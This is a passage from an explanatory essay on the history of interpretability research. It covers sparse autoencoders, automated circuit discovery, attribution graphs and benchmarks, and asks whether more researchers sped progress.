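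Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the latents captured by replacing the real activations with the reconstructions and running the rest of the model. This made the model's predictions worse, but only 21 percent as much as replacing the activations with zeros did, which researchers describe as recovering 79 percent of the loss. The largest SAE, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

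### The year before the first results

People were training SAEs on images by 2011, according to a short history in *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Language-model researchers therefore did not have to invent the SAE, but they lacked a good reason to expect that one would find anything.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) showed small networks learning to use superposition during training when the features they needed were rare. It also compared superposition to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements, which is possible when most of the numbers are zero.

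The first substantial results came about a year later. Bricken and colleagues spent part of that year on approaches that failed. They explored all three ways *Toy Models* had suggested to deal with superposition: build models that don't have it, find a dictionary for a model that does, or combine the two. When they forced a model's neurons to fire one at a time, superposition disappeared, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They worked out that a model with too few neurons can often predict text better by using one neuron for two unrelated things than by ignoring one of them.

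They also tried standard dictionary learning methods, which had problems with overfitting, before settling on the SAE. The SAE is a weaker method, which they came to see as an advantage because a stronger one might extract information from the activations that the model itself can't use.

A group of outside researchers also started from *Toy Models*. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report on SAEs before the end of 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) extended that work to two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its five co-authors, including Sharkey, came from small nonprofits and a training programme.

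GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent and then used the description to predict where else the latent would be active. The predictions were better for SAE latents than for single neurons or the directions that older statistical methods found. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

Bricken and colleagues published their study on 4 October 2023, only weeks afterwards.

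### Three repairs for the same fault

The sparsity penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains exactly one unit of Texas and the SAE has already learned the right arrow. Perfect reconstruction requires a latent value f of 1, but the loss is (1 − f)² + αf, which is lowest when f = 1 − α/2. If α is 1, the loss is lowest when the latent is 0.5.

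Statisticians had described this effect in 1996, and by April 2024 Wright and Sharkey had pointed it out in SAEs. Over the next few months, two laboratories published three designs that avoid it.

Google DeepMind's design came first, in April 2024. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into one part that decides which latents are active and another that estimates how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part, so the estimates no longer shrink. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAE typically needed half as many active latents as the original design for a similar reconstruction. Gated SAEs take up to 50 percent more computing to train, so the team gave the original design 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair.

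In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK design keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting α until they get roughly the number they want. The TopK idea dates from 2013. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the original design and about as well as the Gated one.

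The third design, again from DeepMind, came in July. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used an operation called JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold. Suppose the encoder's reading for Texas is 1 when Texas is present but sometimes 0.3 when it is absent. The original design can remove the false 0.3 by subtracting 0.3 from every reading, but this also lowers the true reading to 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 sets the false reading to zero and leaves the true one at 1.

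A threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually leaves the loss for any one activation exactly the same, so there is no indication of which way to move it. But among many activations, a few always fall close to the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used those to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

| Design | Published | How it limits active latents | Reconstruction at equal sparsity |
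|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2023 | Penalty on the latents' values | Baseline |
| Gated | April 2024 | Separate decision about which latents are active | Better than the original |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps only the k largest | Better than the original, similar to Gated |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Learned threshold for each latent | Better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better |

The TopK and JumpReLU teams reported their gains as curves rather than single figures, so we can't add the improvements together. But most of the gain seems to have come with the first fix, and the later designs were simpler to tune or took less compute to train.

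### From thousands of latents to millions

Bricken and colleagues had expected size to be the next obstacle. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain. They predicted that much of the field's agenda would depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and thought the leading AI companies were well equipped for it. In Soares's terms, they expected this part of the work to become parallelizable.

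They were right about the engineering. On 21 May 2024, less than eight months after the one-layer study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, about 8,300 times as many as the SAE that Bricken and colleagues had studied most closely.

Gao and colleagues noted that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore seems to include about 22 million dead latents.

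About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues described a 16-million-latent SAE trained on 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. In their tests, up to 90 percent of latents died without preventive measures. To keep latents alive, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Only 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic's SAE had, though the dictionary was half the size.

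Google DeepMind then made large numbers of SAEs available to people without a lab's computing power. In the summer of 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the newer Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders, which are related tools for tracing circuits.

Researchers have also kept changing the design of SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes some that are trained to reconstruct activations at several dictionary sizes, and others trained to preserve the model's behaviour rather than just its activations. Dictionary size changes what the latents represent. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

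### Why so many people could share the work

All these teams were trying to improve the same thing. The DeepMind and OpenAI researchers both used the design and loss function from Bricken and colleagues as their baseline, so they could show improvements without first arguing about what counted as an improvement.

They could also measure improvements with little effort, because a computer can count the active latents and check the reconstruction without anyone inspecting the latents. Asking people whether latents are interpretable is slower and less conclusive. When the Gated team had raters judge 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, the Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 2. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so the team concluded only that the Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability.

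Public models also mattered, because anyone can download Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma and record its activations. Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic and later involved in both DeepMind designs, replicated the main results of Bricken and colleagues on a different one-layer model. His summary appeared with their paper, along with two trained SAEs and a tutorial for newcomers.

People then built tools that spared others from repeating the same work. The DeepMind raters examined latents with an open-source viewer that Callum McDougall wrote. OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Newcomers can now train and load SAEs with the shared code library SAELens, look up individual latents on the website Neuronpedia, and compare designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Trammell would call these tools parallelization technology.

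However, a score that is easy to share can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store an entry for every possible activation. It would then get an ideal score, because it could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, without explaining anything.

They also showed that the usual measure can make an SAE look better than it is. Their GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by the measure that gave Bricken and colleagues 79 percent. But when they inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The 98.2 percent figure is so high because the measure compares the SAE with replacing a layer with zeros, which damages the model so badly that almost anything is better.

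Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of success for quite some time and found nothing satisfactory. Half a year later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on how to judge whether a latent is interpretable. In 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still warned that the Gated design's better reconstruction does not establish that its latents are more interpretable. In the same period, SAEs had grown from thousands of latents to millions. Researchers improved SAEs on the agreed metrics much faster than they worked out which metrics to aim for, though tests on real tasks later gave better answers about how useful SAEs are in practice.

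### Speed or waste?

Several teams reached the same result at almost the same time. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published the first substantial SAE results within weeks of each other. In spring 2024, while the Gated SAE team was finishing its design, Glen Taggart, an independent researcher, found that a threshold much like JumpReLU improved SAEs. Gao and colleagues noticed that other researchers had published the same function in 2014 and 2019 under two other names.

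A second team can speed up a result even if both teams eventually find it. Suppose two teams search independently, and each has a constant monthly chance of success that gives an average wait of 12 months. The first success then comes after 6 months on average, half the wait for one team. The slower team usually finishes much later, with only about an 8 percent chance of succeeding within a month of the faster one.

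If both teams have to work through the same steps, and each step takes a fixed time, they finish together and the extra team doesn't make the result arrive any sooner. Results that arrive within weeks of each other fit this explanation better than a search that depends on luck. Both 2023 teams started from *Toy Models*, and each took about a year.

This isn't strong evidence, because the teams didn't choose their publication dates independently. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham and several of his co-authors for comments on their draft, so Cunningham's team knew that paper was coming and may have hurried to publish their own.

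The second result was also useful in itself, because repeated findings help in a field without a trusted measure of success. Bricken and colleagues had studied only a one-layer model, and they cited the work on larger models as a reason to think their findings would generalise. The Gated team wrote that Taggart's result gave them more confidence in their own. The clearest waste was rediscovering old mathematics. Statisticians had written about shrinkage for almost thirty years, and someone who knew their work could have warned the field in 2023.

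### Which steps had to wait

The longest chain of dependent steps runs from *Toy Models* in September 2022 to the first substantial SAE results a year later, then to the Gated design in April 2024, JumpReLU in July and Gemma Scope that summer. JumpReLU built on the Gated design because Rajamanoharan and colleagues had shown that a Gated SAE is equivalent to one with a threshold, and the team then needed a better way to train it. The chain took just under two years, more than half of it before those first results.

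Different teams could do other steps at the same time. TopK needed only the 2023 baseline and an idea from 2013, so OpenAI could develop it without waiting for DeepMind's Gated design. Anthropic scaled up the original ReLU design while DeepMind was improving it. One team doing all this in sequence would surely have taken longer.

But this shows the benefit of having several teams, and those teams were small. The three new designs came from 18 people in total, six of whom worked on both of DeepMind's designs. Even large teams relied on a few people for the central part of the work. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists 24 authors, who divided up the software, the visualisations and the analysis of individual latents, but the others singled out Bricken and Templeton for how much work they did on the algorithm itself.

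Most of the field's growth also came too late to explain the progress. Three-quarters of the rise in yearly interpretability preprints between 2023 and 2025 came in the final year, after the main designs, the large SAEs and the free collections had appeared. Computing power explains the scaling better than headcount does, since few groups could have trained an SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations however many people they hired.

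## What did more researchers speed up in finding circuits?

Work on circuits is a better test of the effect of adding people than work on SAEs, because the early steps needed very little computing power. From 2022 to 2024, much of the circuits work used GPT-2 small, a free language model that runs on an ordinary computer, so newcomers with good ideas could test them right away. In 2022, five people traced a circuit by hand. By 2026, free software could trace a prompt through a much larger model in a minute or two, though a person still had to interpret the result.

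### A circuit traced by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time.

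GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head copies information from one word's position to another's. Each layer also has an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of the 144 heads the model uses for the task.

Their basic tool was activation patching, which means copying part of a network's activity on one input into its run on another. The researcher writes a corrupted version of the sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so there is no single right answer. She runs the model on the corrupted sentence and saves every head's output. Then she runs it on the original sentence, replacing one head's output with the saved one. If the model still predicts "Mary" as strongly as before, that head probably doesn't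 matter for the task. If the prediction becomes much weaker, the head was carrying information needed for the task.

Wang and colleagues measured the preference as a logit difference, the model's raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John. The average was 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. They also developed path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. They used it to work backwards from the model's output, testing at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had just found.

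In rough terms, some heads in the circuit they found detect that John has appeared before. Other heads pass this on and steer later heads' attention away from John. The later heads, which Wang and colleagues named name movers, copy the name they still attend to, which is Mary. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It uses 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a word position, which they counted because a head can matter at one word and not at another.

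To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each component outside it, except the MLPs, with that component's average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance, a percentage called its faithfulness score.

The circuit did worse on a harder test. If it contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should lower performance equally in both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads where this failed and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the preference they were trying to explain. When they disabled all the name movers at once, performance dropped by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than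 the full circuit did, even though it was easier to show that the cruder circuit was incomplete. So a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

Knowing the circuit did help them predict a mistake. The circuit picks out the name that appears only once, so adding a sentence that repeats Mary should cause errors. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time with such a sentence, compared with less than 1 percent without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

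It's hard to estimate the labour in months. The five people who worked on *Interpretability in the Wild* designed separate experiments for each group of attention heads, skipped some checks for lack of time and didn't study the MLPs in detail. They had also chosen a task with a simple solution that a person can write down. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda called the circuit they found maybe the third well-understood one in a real model. Anthropic later expected a single model to contain millions of circuits.

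### Pruning one connection at a time

Arthur Conmy, one of the five, then helped to automate part of the job. About five months after the IOI study, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, pointed out that people who found circuits had all followed the same steps. They chose a behaviour and prompts that bring it out, decided which units (such as heads or single neurons) to study, and patched repeatedly until they had removed everything that didn't matter. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), to do the patching.

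ACDC treats the model as a graph whose connections carry activations from one component to another. Starting at the output, it tests each incoming connection by replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a threshold, τ, ACDC permanently deletes the connection, so a higher τ leaves a smaller circuit. It then does the same for earlier components until it reaches the input.

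One test of ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits, used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already found the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and those researchers had found all 68. The connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

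Conmy and colleagues nevertheless called ACDC "not robust". Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it tested connections. On his website, Conmy gives an example of a circuit it would miss entirely. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the output, and the threshold τ is 2. Removing each head changes the output by only 1, so ACDC deletes all five, although together they add 5. He also notes that ACDC finds connections but doesn't explain what they do.

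Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose patching takes 80 hours of a 100-hour project. Even if an algorithm does it instantly, someone still has to spend 20 hours choosing the behaviour, choosing the units and explaining the result, so the project goes at most five times as fast.

### Three passes instead of thousands

ACDC is slow because it needs a new run of the model for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate, six months after ACDC appeared. The software that trains neural networks can calculate how steeply the output rises or falls as any activation changes, and it gets all these slopes in one backward pass through the model. Attribution patching multiplies each slope by the change that a patch would make:

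estimated effect = (corrupted value − original value) × slope

Suppose a connection carries a value of 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in that value near 2. The estimated effect of patching is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection in the model, and the researcher keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

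The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from 2 to 0. If the curve flattens on the way, the real effect might be only −0.5. Syed and colleagues found errors like this in a small model that completes Python documentation. Their estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, attribution patching recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggested using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the remaining connections.

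Researchers have kept working on these errors. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues made the circuits more faithful with integrated gradients, which average the slope over the whole change instead of using its value at the start. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

ACDC and attribution patching are better evidence that adding people speeds up research than anything in the history of SAEs. Much of the ACDC work took place during REMIX, a programme at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. The work on attribution patching grew out of a hackathon prototype from ARENA, a training programme that Callum McDougall organised. Nobody needed a large computing budget, so the speedup probably came from the extra people. But people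 still had to find a few circuits by hand before they could see which part of the work to automate. Conmy also co-wrote all three studies, so the later teams included someone who had worked on the earlier ones.

### From heads to latents

A list of heads doesn't explain much if a head does several unrelated jobs, or if several heads share one job. Once SAEs worked on language models, researchers could build circuits from latents instead. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2024 with sparse feature circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how they applied the method to subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the keys" take "are" rather than "is". A part of such a circuit can be a latent that responds to plural nouns, which is far more informative than a head's number.

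However, SAEs describe the activation at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns one activation into the next. To learn how a latent before the MLP affects a latent after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through all the neurons in between, and the result changes from one input to another. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. Because the transcoder does this with a few active latents at a time, it can stand in for the MLP, and researchers can read off the fixed connections between its latents.

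Nobody could have taken these steps in 2022, however many people had been available, because they depended on the SAE results of late 2023.

### Tracing one prompt in Claude

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) extended transcoders into a method for tracing single prompts through a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All 27 authors, including McDougall and Hoagy Cunningham, were at Anthropic for at least part of the work. Before joining, McDougall had worked on ARENA and Cunningham on one of the first SAE papers.

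The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gave them a model that was easier for people to interpret than the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong.

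A replacement that is right half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added terms that correct the transcoder's errors, and held the attention heads' behaviour fixed. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the replacement reaches the answer in the same way.

They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributed to each later one. The contribution is the first latent's strength times the weight between the two. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppose the Texas latent has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the Austin latent, and the "capital" latent has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4. Their contributions are 1.5 and 0.8, so the Austin latent becomes active if the total, 2.3, exceeds its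 threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so software removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of latents and other nodes tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the explanation. A person then groups similar latents and names each group. When Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the simplified graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Ameisen and colleagues didn't try to measure whether their groupings were sensible, and left readers to judge.

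Researchers tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interfering with the real model. Switching off one latent affected others roughly as the graph predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed both the model and its replacement, the two responses were similar one layer later and differed more with every layer after that. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but didn't fix this problem, and they made the predicted effect sizes less accurate.

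Holding attention fixed also means that the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. The main step in the IOI circuit steers the name movers' attention away from John, so a 2025 attribution graph of the same sentence would have left out much of what Wang and colleagues found in 2022.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from that quarter. This falls far short of Amodei's scanner, but they were studying a commercial model, and the examples cover several kinds of behaviour rather than one carefully selected task in GPT-2 small.

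### What other groups did with it

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of public models, nine weeks after the method appeared. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, the group behind the website Neuronpedia. The site runs the tool in a browser, so a newcomer can trace a prompt without writing code.

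By 6 August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind had published a joint set of replications and extensions (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues), which lists 18 authors. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced it together with free cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire ran its own check of the method on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", because people already knew roughly what the circuit should look like. Its researchers thought their results supported the method, but they also saw hints that it divides up the computation differently from earlier work.

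Replication had also been quick before. ACDC recovered part of the IOI circuit about five months after Wang and colleagues published it, and the joint replications of attribution graphs took a little over four months. Nanda's replication of the first Anthropic SAE results came out at the same time as the results. Members of the original team also took part in both circuit replications. So the time from method to replication didn't clearly fall. The groups replicating attribution graphs did get through much more work in that time, because attribution graphs require someone to train transcoders for each new model first, whereas anyone could download GPT-2 small and the IOI code.

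Work that builds on the method spread widely in the following year:

- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the public library on the Qwen-3 models. Making a graph took seconds for the smallest and a minute or two for a model with 14 billion parameters.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended the method to a Gemma model that takes both images and text.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to models that generate images. When the researchers used the graphs to change a model's habitual colours for objects, they did better than with a simpler way of choosing latents, but in one model they still destroyed a third of the objects.
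- *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced another free library for training cross-layer transcoders.
- Neuronpedia (2026) added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces attention as well, support for transcoders trained at Meta, and a viewer for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers.

These projects could run at the same time because they shared a method and most of its software, which is another example of Trammell's parallelization technology. The addition of attention tracing is especially good evidence that sharing helped, because a group outside Anthropic helped fill a gap that the original team had pointed out.

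### One circuit, many scores

More circuits are useful only if researchers can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The usual test is faithfulness, as in the 87 percent for IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, checked how much that figure depends on the way the experimenter switches off the rest of the network. They kept the circuit the same and changed the test:

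| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one corrupted sentence instead of an average over many | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Make the replacement at every word position, not only the ones the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over a larger set of sentences | Higher |
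| Put the recipient's name second instead of first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, instead of averaging first | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit gave Mary a bigger lead over John than the whole model does, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated John as more likely. The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a typical score well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues thought that with a different test, the original team might have had much less confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

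The scores also varied from sentence to sentence. The middle half could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87 percent while scoring far above 100 percent on some sentences and far below it on others.

The whole field had this problem. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, so nobody could compare their scores directly. The problem also affected comparisons between algorithms. One test for ACDC used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program, so that researchers would know the right circuit in advance. In one of these transformers, a connection carries only the position of each word. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information, which makes the connection seem essential. But word positions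 are the same in every sentence, so replacing the activation with one from another sentence changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary.

Conmy and colleagues had included it in the reference circuit they tested their algorithms against, although those algorithms switched connections off in a way that makes it look unnecessary. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to errors in the reference circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined that circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search, and made all the algorithms work on connections, ACDC and its two rivals recovered the circuit perfectly.

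They concluded that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until researchers specify how to switch off the rest of the model. For IOI, replacing activations with zeros is the right choice for a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages is better for one who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. The scores are therefore less arbitrary than they first appear, because different tests answer different questions, but in most studies the researchers hadn't said which question they were asking. Better scoring also wouldn't settle whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation.

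The check needed three people, a free model and a circuit published in 2022, and it came out 20 months after the circuit. In that time, researchers had produced two generations of algorithms and judged both largely by how well they matched circuits found by hand.

### A common benchmark

In April 2025, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared way to compare methods across four tasks and five models. One part scores methods that find circuits. The other scores methods that look for a particular concept in a model's activations, such as which name the model is about to output.

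Attribution patching and related methods did best at finding circuits, along with methods that learn which components to switch off. Attribution patching, the 2023 estimate that takes little compute, had therefore still done well in a fairer comparison, and Mueller and colleagues said the benchmark made them more confident that the field had made real progress. In the search for concepts, SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that learns from labelled examples beat both. By then, many researchers had replaced neurons with latents in their circuits because latents are easier for people to read. That may still have been a reasonable choice, but the result shows that a readable unit isn't necessarily a better guide to what the model is using.

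Once the MIB benchmark existed, many people could work on it at once. Later in 2025, a workshop ran an open competition on it with a public leaderboard. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved circuit finding by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. They improved the search for concepts with more flexible, nonlinear methods.

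The competition scored each circuit method by its faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. If everyone follows the same procedure, the scores are comparable, which solves the problem of seven studies each using a different one. But a shared procedure may still measure the wrong thing, so a method can score higher without making anyone surer that its circuits describe what the model does.

The gain in speed is much easier to see than the gain in confidence. At the end of 2022, Nanda could count the well-understood circuits in real models on one hand. A computer can now draw a graph in a minute, but people still have to read it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relied on human experts to derive each final circuit, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tried to reduce the labour of labelling groups of latents. Different people can study different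 prompts, so a larger field will understand more of them. But if the method gives a satisfying account of only a quarter of prompts, ten times as many readers will produce ten times as many satisfying accounts without being able to explain the other three-quarters, which would require a better method.

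## Why did it take until 2025 to learn what sparse autoencoders are good for?

By the end of summer 2024, researchers had SAEs with millions of latents, three improved designs and a collection that anyone could download for free. They still had little idea whether SAEs did any practical job better than simpler tools. Much of the answer came between January and March 2025, when three teams published comparisons and SAEs did worse in nearly all of them. Whether the wait looks like serial research or had some other cause depends on whether anyone could have run those comparisons in 2023 or 2024.

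A few people had already tried SAEs on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists three encouraging studies and two discouraging ones, all from 2024. The encouraging ones used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a language model from writing regular expressions (text search patterns). In the other two, SAE latents were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography, and worse than simpler methods at making a model forget about bioweapons. Each encouraging study covered a single example, and they varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with alternatives.

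### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in January, was the first of the three comparisons. It tested methods on two tasks using Google's Gemma 2 models. Detection means telling from the model's activations whether a text contains a concept, and steering means making the model bring the concept into its answers. *AxBench* sampled 500 concepts for each task from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's latents, so each concept was one that some latent supposedly represented, which should have favoured SAEs.

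For each concept, another language model wrote training examples. Most of the rival methods learned from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The simplest rival, difference-in-means, averages the activations in each half and subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. In the earlier example, where an activation has two numbers, if activations average (0.9, 0.1) on texts about Texas and (0.1, 0.1) on other texts, the difference is (0.8, 0), which points in the Texas direction.

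The detection score, called AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores so that a zero on any one made the total zero, as would happen with an answer that fluently praised the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the question.

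| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the failure at detection came from the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explained at least part of the poor result. When they used the training examples to choose a latent instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but that was only about as good as counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

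Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later showed in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels do help with steering. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma and looked for latents active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each. On several forums, SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. Prompting still did better.

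This result partly restores the case for SAEs, but it came from an easier test. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a long list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept can't count on finding a well-matched latent for it.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs more broadly, on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. An ordinary probe learns to answer from the whole activation. Their SAE probes used only the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The researchers expected this restriction to help when the data were poor, because a probe limited to meaningful concepts should be less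 likely to learn accidental patterns in the sample.

To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary probing methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and measures its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to her options and checked whether her test score rose. This guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the best one, which may have scored well only by luck.

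With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer far more common than the other, or flipping up to half of the training labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

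They also used eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on these datasets. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The SAE probe relied on eight latents, including a sensible one for mentions of living rooms and a strange one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the altered sentences by just 0.024.

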